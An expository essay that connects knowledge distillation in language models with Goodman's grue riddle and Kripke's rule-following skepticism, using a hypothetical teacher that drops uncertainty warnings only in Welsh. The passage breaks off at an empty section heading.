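# Rule-Following, Grue and the Behavior of Student Models Outside Their Training Data

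## Distillation and the inputs its training data leaves out

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a large group of models into a single small one. Developers usually distill a large model because a small student can give nearly the same answers and costs less to run. They now do this routinely with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose written solutions, including intermediate steps, were used to train much smaller models.

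A student learns from a finite sample of its teacher's behavior, and people then use it on inputs outside that sample. Many different teachers could have produced the same sample but would respond differently to those other inputs. Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in 1955, when he used an invented color word, "grue", to argue that the same observations support incompatible predictions. In 1982, Saul Kripke used an invented arithmetical function, "quus", to argue that nothing about a person's past calculations settles which rule that person was following. Distillation is an unusually clear example for both arguments, because the sample is a computer file and the learner is a list of numbers that anyone with access can copy and rerun.

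### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any answer so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, determine the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues recommended thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than as its particular weights, since a smaller student model can share the mapping but can't hold all the weights.

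In distillation, a developer writes or collects prompts, runs the teacher on each one and stores the answers, along with the teacher's next-token probabilities if the developer has access to them. This finite collection of prompts and teacher outputs is called the transfer set. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the student's probabilities on the transfer set are from the stored outputs, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many steps, the student gives high probability to the teacher's answers.

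Often the developer has only text, for instance because a company sells access to the teacher without revealing its probabilities. Let the transfer set contain $N$ prompts, let $x^{(i)}$ be the $i$-th prompt, and let $y^{(i)}_t$ be the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer to it. Write $c^{(i)}_t$ for the context at that position, meaning the prompt plus the part of the answer before position $t$. The loss is

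$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_S\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid c^{(i)}_t;\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $p_S$ for the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token in that context. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the loss falls as the teacher's tokens become more likely under the student. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this is just ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

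With the probabilities in hand, the developer can ask for more. The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's next-token distribution to the student's:

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{v\in V} p_T\big(v \mid c^{(i)}_t\big)\,\log\frac{p_T\big(v \mid c^{(i)}_t\big)}{p_S\big(v \mid c^{(i)}_t;\theta\big)}.$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $v$ runs over its tokens, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. The innermost sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "probably" and 0.3 to "certainly" at some position, and the student gives 0.5 to each, the divergence there is $0.7\log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3\log(0.3/0.5) \approx 0.08$, and training pulls the student toward 0.7 and 0.3. Text alone gives a cruder signal. Cui and Pei (2026) point out in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge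 Distillation?* that the developer usually stores one answer per prompt, because nobody can compute the teacher's distribution over all possible answers. If the sampled answer contains "certainly" at that position, that training step pushes the student toward "certainly".

Teacher probabilities can carry information about inputs that the transfer set omits. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the transfer set. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. That rose to 98.6% when the researchers raised the student's offset for the class "3" by an amount they chose to do well on the test set. The student's only information about 3s had come from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. The result is impressive, though 3s are handwritten digits much like the ones in the transfer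 set.

Both losses sum only over contexts in the transfer set. Fang and colleagues point out that in use, the student continues from text it generated itself, so an early departure from the teacher's wording can lead it into a context that training never covered. On-policy distillation, the subject of *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), narrows that gap. The student generates the answers during training and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them, but the prompts are still a finite list.

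### A teacher and its rival

The real teacher, T, adds a warning such as "I'm not sure" whenever its answer is a guess, in every language. An answer counts as a guess here if sampling T repeatedly would give conflicting answers. A hypothetical second teacher, T\*, has exactly T's next-token probabilities in every context except Welsh ones, where it states its guesses as facts.

A developer distills T on 100,000 prompts, all in English and all with English answers. T\* can be called a rival teacher, meaning a possible teacher that agrees with the real one on the whole transfer set but differs somewhere else. If T\* replaced T and the random draws stayed the same, every stored answer, stored probability, loss value and weight update would be unchanged, so the developer would end up with exactly the same student.

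Like T\*, real models express certainty differently from one language to another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with prompts that called for a phrase of confidence or doubt. In answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 42% of these phrases were strong in English and 80% in Mandarin, while in Japanese most were weak. Of the strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. The differences partly track how speakers of these languages write, so they are a matter of degree, whereas T\* changes abruptly.

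Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, test something closer to the Welsh case. They gave models mathematical problems with missing or contradictory information, in English, French and Greek, and told the models that they could declare a problem unsolvable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was markedly better at flagging unsolvable problems in English than in the other two languages. A variant with additional Greek training flagged them more often in Greek than in English, but in Greek it also wrongly flagged more of the solvable ones. So how often a model declares a problem unsolvable can depend on the language, and further training can change this more in one language than in another, which tests in English alone would miss.

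### How many rivals there are

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The buyer cannot have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, the English transfer set rules out a teacher that regularly states English guesses as facts, but it is consistent with both T and T\*. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) discuss the same difficulty in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* under the name "identifiability", which is whether the distillation data can distinguish a student that matches the teacher everywhere from one that matches it only on those data.

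More data rules out only particular rivals. Adding Welsh prompts to the transfer set rules out T\*, but not a teacher that states guesses as facts only in Breton, or one that does so only in Welsh answers longer than a thousand words.

Many possible teachers agree with T on the transfer set but differ from it elsewhere. Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions are absent from the transfer set. A possible teacher could answer each of them either way, whatever it answered elsewhere, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of answers, only one of which matches T's. Each further question doubles the total, which reaches about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ at 100 questions. Even these figures are too low, because a teacher has a probability of answering "yes", which can take any value between 0 and 1.

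The count alone is no cause for alarm, because most of these completions follow no pattern and the number of possibilities does not indicate which are likely. But it does show that something other than the transfer set must determine which completion the student learns. For any question outside the transfer set, exactly half of the 1,048,576 completions have "yes" and half have "no", so a learner that gave equal weight to every completion consistent with its data would favor neither answer.

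A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. His examples include a preference for simple generalizations and knowledge of the subject. "Bias" is not a criticism in this sense, and a learner without any could not predict anything new. But a more strongly biased learner does not necessarily predict better, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* also notes.

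A student's inductive bias comes from its network design, its training algorithm, and its weights when distillation begins, which usually reflect a great deal of earlier training on other text. Cui and Pei point out that two students with identical training data can still differ substantially because they started from different random weights. So students trained on the same transfer set from different starting points can behave differently in Welsh, although T and T\* would yield the same student from the same starting point.

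### Unseen inputs and off-distribution inputs

Some rivals are easier than others to expose with more of the same data. An input is off-distribution when the process that generated the transfer set would never, or almost never, produce it. If the developer drew the 100,000 prompts from the questions of English-speaking users, a new question from such a user is unseen but not off-distribution, while a question in Welsh is both.

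If a rival visibly departs from T on one English prompt in a thousand, the chance that 100,000 independent draws would all miss those prompts is $0.999^{100{,}000}$, which is less than one in $10^{43}$. But T\* matches T on every English prompt, so even ten million more would not rule it out. In practice, a developer can become more confident about English answers by adding English prompts, but has to think of Welsh before they can include any Welsh prompts.

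Real transfer sets have gaps of this kind in important areas. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a transfer set captures only part of the teacher's behavior, and that rare or context-dependent behavior gets less supervision than the patterns that dominate the set. They focus on truthfulness and ethical judgment, where a student can differ considerably from its teacher even when their overall scores match. Warnings about guesses plausibly also get little supervision, since a set made up mostly of easy questions would contain few of them.

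### Prediction, imitation and error

The student now goes to users in Wales. The transfer set doesn't settle how it will answer in Welsh. It fits the natural inference that warnings will accompany guesses in Welsh as they do in English, but it fits T\* equally well. An observer therefore needs a reason to expect one continuation over the other, which is the problem Goodman raised with grue. The student's earlier training provides further evidence, and running the student on Welsh prompts shows directly how it answers them.

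Even an observer who has the student's weights and knows what it would output for any prompt could not determine from these alone which teacher it imitates. If the student states its Welsh guesses as facts, it can be described as imitating T\* or as imitating T badly. T produced the transfer set and T\* never existed, but a transfer set from T\* would have led to the same weights, so the difference between the two descriptions has to lie outside the student. Whether the student's history is enough to make one of them correct is disputed, and Kripke's quus is the standard example used to argue for doubt.

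Whether the student has made an error depends on the standard used to judge it. If it states a Welsh guess as fact, that is a mistake by comparison with T but exactly right by comparison with T\*. A developer who wanted a model that warns its users would call it a defect whichever teacher the student resembles. If the guess happened to be true, a test that scores only whether answers are correct would give it full marks.

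Stanton and colleagues separate two of these standards, fidelity and generalization. Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and generalization is how well the student predicts new data of the same kind. A student with the same architecture as its teacher is sometimes more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if their predictions differ. The same output can be a failure of copying and an improvement in accuracy, so what counts as a student's error is indefinite until someone specifies the standard.

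## Goodman's grue problem and the patterns in a teacher's outputs

The choice between T and T\* has the same form as a problem about green emeralds that the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983; first published 1955).

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Pick a future time t. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. No stone has to change color to be grue. The word sorts objects by their color and by whether anyone looked at them in time. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out the argument with a thousand emeralds. Slightly expanded, it runs like this:

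1. Before t, people examine a thousand emeralds, and every one is green.
2. A generalization gains support from its instances.
3. Each of the thousand is an instance of "all emeralds are green", so that generalization gains support.
4. Each of the thousand is also grue, since it is green and someone examined it before t. So "all emeralds are grue" has the same thousand instances and gains the same support.
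5. Take an emerald that nobody examines before t. If all emeralds are green, it is green. If all emeralds are grue, it is blue.
6. So the same observations support the prediction that this emerald is green and the prediction that it is blue, equally well.

Nobody can accept step 6. Step 1 is an observation, and steps 3 to 5 only apply step 2 and the definition of grue, so the fault must lie in step 2. Instances support some generalizations but not others, and Goodman called the supported ones *projectible*. Buckner (2020) observes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this term only names the solution, because it doesn't explain what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

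The grue problem differs from the older problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past experience can't prove anything about the future, and he attributed our predictions to habit. Goodman thought it was a mistake to demand a further guarantee. He argued that we justify rules of induction as we justify rules of deduction, by adjusting them until they agree with the particular inferences we accept. "Regularities are where you find them," he wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." But only some regularities produce habits, which he thought Hume had overlooked. For example, every word Goodman's audience had heard from him came before the last sentence of his lecture, but nobody concluded that every word they would ever hear from him would come before it.

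So assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help, because if all emeralds are grue, then nature is uniform with respect to grueness. Likewise, a skeptic about distillation could concede that the student will carry some regularity from T's English answers over into Welsh. That would answer Hume's doubt for this case, but it wouldn't rule out either T or T\*.

### A grue-like predicate for the transfer set

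With the random draws held fixed, each teacher gives one answer per prompt. A model's answer is *switched* if the prompt is in the transfer set and the answer is the one T gives, or if the prompt is not in the transfer set and the answer is the one T\* gives. The developer obtained all 100,000 stored answers by running T on prompts in the transfer set, so every stored answer is switched. The same 100,000 answers are therefore instances of both "all the answers are T's" and "all the answers are switched".

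This doesn't depend on what T\* is like. The stored answers would still be instances if the second half of the definition mentioned a teacher that answers every question in rhyme. But the T\* described in the previous section agrees with T on every English prompt, so the switched answers are T\*'s answers, both on the transfer set and everywhere else. One can then describe them in terms of Welsh, without mentioning the transfer set.

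Goodman called a hypothesis supported if it has positive instances, unviolated if it has no negative ones, and unexhausted if some cases remain open. It is projectible if it meets all three conditions and something overrides every rival that also meets them. The hypotheses that the source is T and that the source is T\* both meet all three conditions, but they make conflicting predictions for Welsh. Which of them is projectible, if either, depends on what could override the other.

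### Why simplicity depends on a vocabulary

The usual first objection to grue is that its definition mentions a time, or that it combines two real colors. Goodman replies by introducing a second word, *bleen*. Bleen swaps the two colors, so it covers the blue things that someone examines before t and the green things that nobody examines by then. "Green" can then be defined in the same way, since an object is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a time.

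A ban on predicates that mention particular times and places would also be too strict. Thorn and Schurz (2024) point out in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* that a survey can legitimately use a random sample to estimate how many members of a group were born in France.

The symmetry carries over to warnings. Call a guess *hedged* if it comes with a warning and *flat* if it doesn't. Call it *wedged* if it is hedged and not in Welsh, or flat and in Welsh, and *unwedged* otherwise. A guess is then hedged if it is wedged and not in Welsh, or unwedged and in Welsh. Each teacher has two descriptions:

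| | With "hedged" and "flat" | With "wedged" and "unwedged" |
|---|---|---|
| T | Guesses are hedged. | Guesses are wedged, except in Welsh, where they are unwedged. |
| T\* | Guesses are hedged, except in Welsh, where they are flat. | Guesses are wedged. |

Someone who follows the advice "prefer the simpler hypothesis" will choose T in the first vocabulary and T\* in the second. More technical versions of the advice have the same problem. Kolmogorov complexity, as Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. But a translator between the two vocabularies above has to define "wedged", which takes about as many symbols as the clause about Welsh,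 so the constant is big enough to reverse the ranking.

A student network has no words, but its inductive bias plays a similar role by making some functions easy to reach through small adjustments and others hard. For a student, "simple" has to mean something like "easy to reach from its starting point", and the transfer set contains no information about that starting point.

### Scorzato's limit on what counts as simple

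Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to rescue simplicity by restricting the vocabulary. On this account, the difficulty goes well beyond emeralds, because anyone can make any theory maximally simple by bundling all its laws into one new symbol, Ξ, and writing the whole theory as "Ξ = 0". This trick ignores measurement, so Scorzato requires each theory to come with a list of the quantities taken to be directly measurable. A single direct measurement must also give a central value inside one convex range, meaning one that includes everything between any two of its points. For example, a single direct measurement with a thermometer can give 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

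Grue fails this test near t. Suppose someone first examines a green stone at almost exactly t, and the clock is slightly imprecise. The stone's color is clearly green, but it may be grue or it may be bleen, so on the grue–bleen scale the measurement splits into two separate ranges. Grue is therefore something people work out from color and time. A theory that uses it has to include the extra definition, and that makes it longer. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory $M$ as

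$$\mathcal{C}(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}\,[P(M')],$$

where $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$. The minimum runs only over formulations that are logically equivalent to $M$ and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" usually fails the second condition.

Scorzato argues that a detector built to measure grue directly would still give split ranges if it internally combined a color reading with a clock reading. Widening the ranges to cover the gap would make it less accurate. A device that did better would need some new physical quantity, and the theory would then need more assumptions. This seems right for emeralds.

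Scorzato's argument works less well for teachers, and its strength differs between the two grue-like predicates above. His example is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its believers could simplify their theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, but then every survey on any topic would have to ask about Bielefeld. "Switched" has a similar defect, because a reader can't tell whether an answer is switched without knowing if its prompt was in the transfer set, which the answer doesn't show. "Wedged" mostly avoids the problem, because the language of an answer is visible in the answer. The exception is text that mixes Welsh and English. If a passage scores 0.9 ± 0.05 for hedging and may or may not count as Welsh, its score for wedging is near 0.9 or near 0.1. Such cases are a small part of the possible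 inputs, so Scorzato's argument is good against "switched" and much weaker against T\*.

Scorzato also claims only that scientists choose simpler theories, not that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Even a clear result in favor of T wouldn't settle whether the student follows the simpler rule.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue". A predicate with such a record is *entrenched*, and a hypothesis with better entrenched predicates overrides a rival with less entrenched ones. Goodman concluded that the line between valid and invalid predictions comes from how people have described the world in words.

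By this standard T wins easily. People have long expected careful speakers to mark their doubts, and nobody has made predictions with "wedged".

The student's nearest equivalent to a record of past predictions is its earlier training, in which each update strengthened whatever helped to predict the next token. A pattern that helped often will have left structure in the weights that distillation can reuse. But that history doesn't favor T as clearly as English vocabulary does. Rathi and colleagues found that models already express confidence differently in different languages, partly because the speakers do. A network that has learned to predict text in many languages has probably often relied on "how people express confidence in this language". So a rule under which warnings vary by language has a track record, although an abrupt switch for Welsh alone probably has none.

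Critics of entrenchment ask how to measure it. Scorzato questions whether a home experiment repeated thousands of times a day should count as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. An old theory with many patches would also be better entrenched than a new one that is simple and accurate, yet scientists are right to switch to the new one. Buckner objects that entrenchment may reflect only historical accident.

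Goodman could accept that entrenchment is an accident of history, because he aimed to describe how people separate good predictions from bad ones, without a deeper guarantee. The accident hardly matters for a student model. Its training history, sensible or not, is a cause of what it will do in Welsh, which is what the observer wants to predict. The counting problem remains, since nobody has said which past uses of a pattern in training should count, or how much.

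### Similarity and the features that networks use

Willard Van Orman Quine, another American philosopher, looked for the source of entrenchment in biology. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some inborn sense of similarity, Quine wrote in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", and no creature could form a habit. The learner in the previous section that gave equal weight to every completion was in this position, and the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalize the point. In another passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine credits natural selection with the sense of similarity, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Green things, for example, look alike to people because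 noticing them helped their ancestors. The same passage describes how scientific standards gradually replace this inborn sense.

A trained network also has a spacing, because it turns each context into long lists of numbers, and contexts with similar lists tend to get similar outputs. Training that raises the probability of "I'm not sure" after one English guess usually raises it in contexts with similar lists too. If Welsh guesses have lists close to those of English guesses, the student will tend to give the warning in Welsh as well. If their lists are closer to those of other Welsh text, the student may go on answering in Welsh much as it did before distillation.

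Natural selection shaped human judgments of similarity to fit the world, but the student's judgments came from predicting text, and nothing ensures that the student groups contexts as T does. If T and the student learned from similar text, as is often the case, their groupings are probably similar. This inference depends on facts about their training that the transfer set doesn't contain.

Buckner thinks Quine's story leaves a larger gap. Evolution may explain why people rely on "green", but it doesn't show that predicates people find unnatural would fail. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In the best-known case, a network labeled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people couldn't see. Buckner draws on a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that such errors come from features that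 people can't recognize but that help to predict real images. Many researchers had attributed the errors to fitting noise in the training data. In the study, networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural images. When the researchers removed the features that people can't recognize from the training data, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

If the same holds for language models, T and T\* are not the only serious candidates, and people may not have a word for the student's rule. The student might give warnings in response to a statistical property of the prompt that goes along with guessing in English but not reliably in Welsh. This needn't make the student a worse copy of T. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others, and even the same wrong labels, so different networks seem to share some of these features. A student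 could therefore match its teacher on inputs where no human observer would have predicted a match.

Buckner allows that some such features may be artifacts rather than discoveries. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries real information about where the light is but is partly a product of the lens. One test Buckner proposes is to train networks of different designs on the same data and check whether the same feature appears in each. Here, that would mean distilling T into several students of quite different designs and comparing their Welsh answers. If the students agreed, that would be some evidence that their common behavior is not a quirk of one design, though they might also agree because they had all learned from similar text.

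### Natural properties

Quine based similarity on the creature making the predictions, whereas David Lewis, an American metaphysician, based it on the world. On Lewis's view, a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, and things that share one are really alike. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, and grue needs a longer definition than green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes natural kinds in a similar spirit, as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Lewis's ranking breaks Goodman's symmetry because a vocabulary of grue and bleen fits the world less well, even if its speakers find those terms basic.

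Some evidence suggests that natural properties make predictions more reliable. Thorn and Schurz simulated objects as points in a space of four qualities, arranged in clusters that stood for natural kinds. When the sample was small, properties that matched the clusters gave more reliable predictions than properties that didn't. With large random samples, reliable predictions no longer required properties that matched the clusters. The transfer set is large but contains no Welsh, so this second result may not apply to the student's behavior in Welsh.

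In distillation the relevant structure would presumably lie inside the teacher. If one mechanism in T detects uncertainty and produces warnings in every language, then "hedged" corresponds to something real in T and "wedged" doesn't. But T\* could be just as real. A developer who used only English examples to train a model to warn its users might well end up with something close to T\*, and that model's mechanism would itself depend on language. Nobody can tell from the English outputs which kind of mechanism produced them.

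Scorzato also objects that it is easy to write an absurd theory using only natural categories, by combining a crude law with a long list of exceptions. "Welsh" and "warning" are both respectable categories, and T\* is a rule with one exception. Lewis could reply that the exception lengthens the definition, so T\* is still somewhat less natural than T. But T and T\* would have produced the same student, so this difference can't have affected its training. At most, an observer could use naturalness to guess which teacher the student had.

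### Would the answer have been the same if nobody had stored it?

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that the trouble with grue is how the sampled things came to be grue. As Thorn and Schurz state the condition, a property is projectible for a sample only if each thing in the sample that has the property would still have had it if it had not been sampled. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t, but it would not have been grue.

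The transfer set does well on this test because T computes its answer in the same way whether or not anyone stores the result. It would fail, though, if the developer's collection script had silently added "say so if you are unsure" to every prompt. The warnings would then have come from the sampling process, and someone who used T without the script might see few of them. The developer should check for this before extending any pattern.

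Jackson's condition also excludes rivals such as "hedged if the prompt is in the transfer set, and flat otherwise". Every stored guess fits that description, but none would have fitted it if the developer had left its prompt out, since T would still have given a warning. The condition doesn't exclude T\*, because if the developer had left out any English prompt, T's answer to it would still have matched T\*'s. "Switched" also passes, even though it mentions the transfer set, because the two teachers agree on every prompt the developer used.

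Thorn and Schurz think Jackson's condition is probably necessary but not sufficient. They also require the sample to be random, and they strengthen Jackson's condition into what they call domain stability, which means that choosing a different sample would not change the intrinsic properties of things. A property is intrinsic if having it depends only on what the thing itself is like. In their simulations, a computer drew 100 objects at random from 10,000 and compared how common a property was in the sample and in the whole. The average gap stayed below 0.04 no matter how common the property was. They also tested a grue-like property, which sampled objects have if they have the original property and unsampled objects have if they lack it. For that property the gap reached 0.99. A grue speaker might object that grue is the intrinsic property. Thorn and Schurz reply that whether a property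 is intrinsic doesn't vary between speakers, so if two speakers disagree about it, one of them is wrong.

In distillation the stability requirement is easy to meet, because storing an answer doesn't change T's weights. But the argument fails for Welsh prompts because it also requires random sampling, and the developer sampled only English prompts. The guarantee therefore covers only English prompts.

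Even ideal sampling may not be enough to justify extending a pattern to unobserved cases. Thorn and Schurz describe a device that computes an unknown function, taking any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returning 0 or 1. An observer tries 1,000 random inputs, and all the results fit some function $f$, such as "1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones". They also fit $f^*$, which agrees with $f$ on those 1,000 inputs and disagrees on the other 999,001. Thorn and Schurz hold that neither function is projectible unless the observer has justified expectations about which functions such a device is likely to compute.

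That looks too strict if someone proposed $f$ before the test. If $f$ were wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance of 1,000 random inputs all agreeing with it would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Nobody could have proposed $f^*$ in advance, because its definition uses the list of sampled inputs. But anyone could have described T\* before the developer wrote any prompts, so this defense of $f$ doesn't work for T.

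What remains is the observer's prior expectations. Let $D$ be the transfer set. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(T^* \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid T^*)} \cdot \frac{P(T)}{P(T^*)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(T^*)},$$

because both teachers give the stored answers exactly the same probability. If an observer thought T nine times as likely as T\* before seeing the data, it is still nine times as likely after 100,000 examples. Evidence for a figure like that has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of other models in several languages. The gap between languages that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found is a reason to put the figure lower than one might have guessed.

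## Kripke's argument about plus and quus, applied to a trained network

Odds of nine to one on T make sense only if there is a fact for the odds to be about. There is a fact about the source of the transfer set, because the developer ran T. It is less clear whether there is a fact about which teacher the student imitates. Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he allowed that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his way of putting it.

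### A skeptic about one sum

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, if she still means by "+" what she has always meant. According to the skeptic, her "+" has always stood for quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

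Every sum that Jones has done so far is also a correct answer to a quus problem. The skeptic doesn't question her memory or her arithmetic, and agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetic, whatever anyone means by any sign. It is the correct answer to the question Jones heard only if her "+" stands for plus, which is all the skeptic disputes. Everyone's past sums include a largest number, so a skeptic can always replace 57 with a threshold above it.

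Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the argument to two premises, that no fact about a speaker makes "+" mean plus rather than quus, and that without such a fact the speaker doesn't mean plus. With the supporting steps written out for Jones, it becomes:

1. All of Jones's past sums involved numbers below 57, and for those numbers plus and quus give the same answers.
2. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.
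3. If Jones meant plus by "+", then some fact made it true that she meant plus rather than quus, and that fact settles what she ought to answer to sums she has never met.
4. Nothing about her past use, her instructions to herself, her mental images, her dispositions or anything else is such a fact.
5. So Jones did not mean plus by "+". By the same reasoning, she did not mean quus.
6. Nothing here depends on Jones, on "+" or on the past. So nobody ever means anything by any word.

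Kripke called the idea that Jones meant quus wild and no doubt false, but asked which fact makes it false. He called the conclusion in step 6 "insane and intolerable". It also seems to defeat itself, because if no words meant anything, the conclusion itself would be meaningless. Most philosophers therefore look for the step that fails, and most of the dispute concerns step 4.

### Instructions, images and simplicity

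Jones's past answers can't show whether she meant plus or quus, because the example is designed so that both fit, much as 100,000 English answers fit both T and T\*. Jones will naturally reply that she learned addition as a method, not as a list of answers. To add two numbers, she could count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic answers that by "count" she has always meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Jones can explain what she means by "count", but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of her explanation too, so at some point she has to apply an instruction without a further instruction about how to apply it.

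Jones could appeal to the law that grouping makes no difference to addition. Quus breaks this law, since (30 ⊕ 30) ⊕ 1 is 60 ⊕ 1, which is 5, while 30 ⊕ (30 ⊕ 1) is 30 ⊕ 31, which is 61. If she has always accepted the law for all numbers, it seems that she can't have meant quus. But she has checked it only on small numbers, and the skeptic can suggest that her "all numbers" covered only cases in which no step reaches 57.

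A mental image of three marbles joining four also doesn't determine what Jones should do with 68 and 57, and neither does any special feeling she has when she adds. She still has to apply whatever comes to mind to the new case.

Kripke dismissed the appeal to simplicity, on which Jones means plus because it is the simpler function. The blog essay by dimenerno (2025), *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, explains that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses that might be true, but the skeptic wants to know what would make either of them true. David Lewis held that adding is a more natural thing to do than "quadding", which is "worse by a disjunction", and that this makes plus the better candidate for what Jones means. On this view, naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means plus, not just evidence for it. Lewis's claim is about which interpretation is correct,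 so the objection that T\*'s lack of naturalness couldn't have affected the student's training doesn't apply to it. But Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions.

Jones could also say that meaning plus is a basic fact about her, which nothing else explains. Kripke thought this reply might be irrefutable but was desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind can settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Boghossian is more sympathetic. Unlike Kripke's skeptic, he concludes only that if physical and functional facts alone fix what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. Someone who is sure that Jones means plus can take this as a reason to doubt that physical and functional facts are all there is to meaning.

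### Goodman's question and Kripke's

Kripke noticed that his quus resembles Goodman's grue. Hacking (2009) recounts in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* that Kripke used Goodman's word to separate the two problems. Goodman asks why people shouldn't predict that grass, which has been grue in the past, will be grue in the future. The skeptic about meaning asks who is to say that people didn't mean grue by "green" in the past.

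Someone can answer Goodman's question about a particular emerald by waiting until t and looking. Waiting doesn't help Jones, because if she answers 125 again tomorrow, the skeptic will say that she has made the same mistake twice or that she now means something new. The skeptic also lets her appeal to any fact about her mind and behavior, however she might know it. For this reason most commentators take the challenge to be about which facts exist, not how anyone could know them, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists Hannah Ginsborg as a dissenter.

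For the student model, Goodman's question is whether, before anyone has tried a Welsh prompt, we should expect its Welsh answers to include warnings. The developer can settle this in an afternoon by running the model. Kripke's question is whether the Welsh answers without warnings are mistakes, and it remains even after the developer has seen all the answers.

### What Jones would have said

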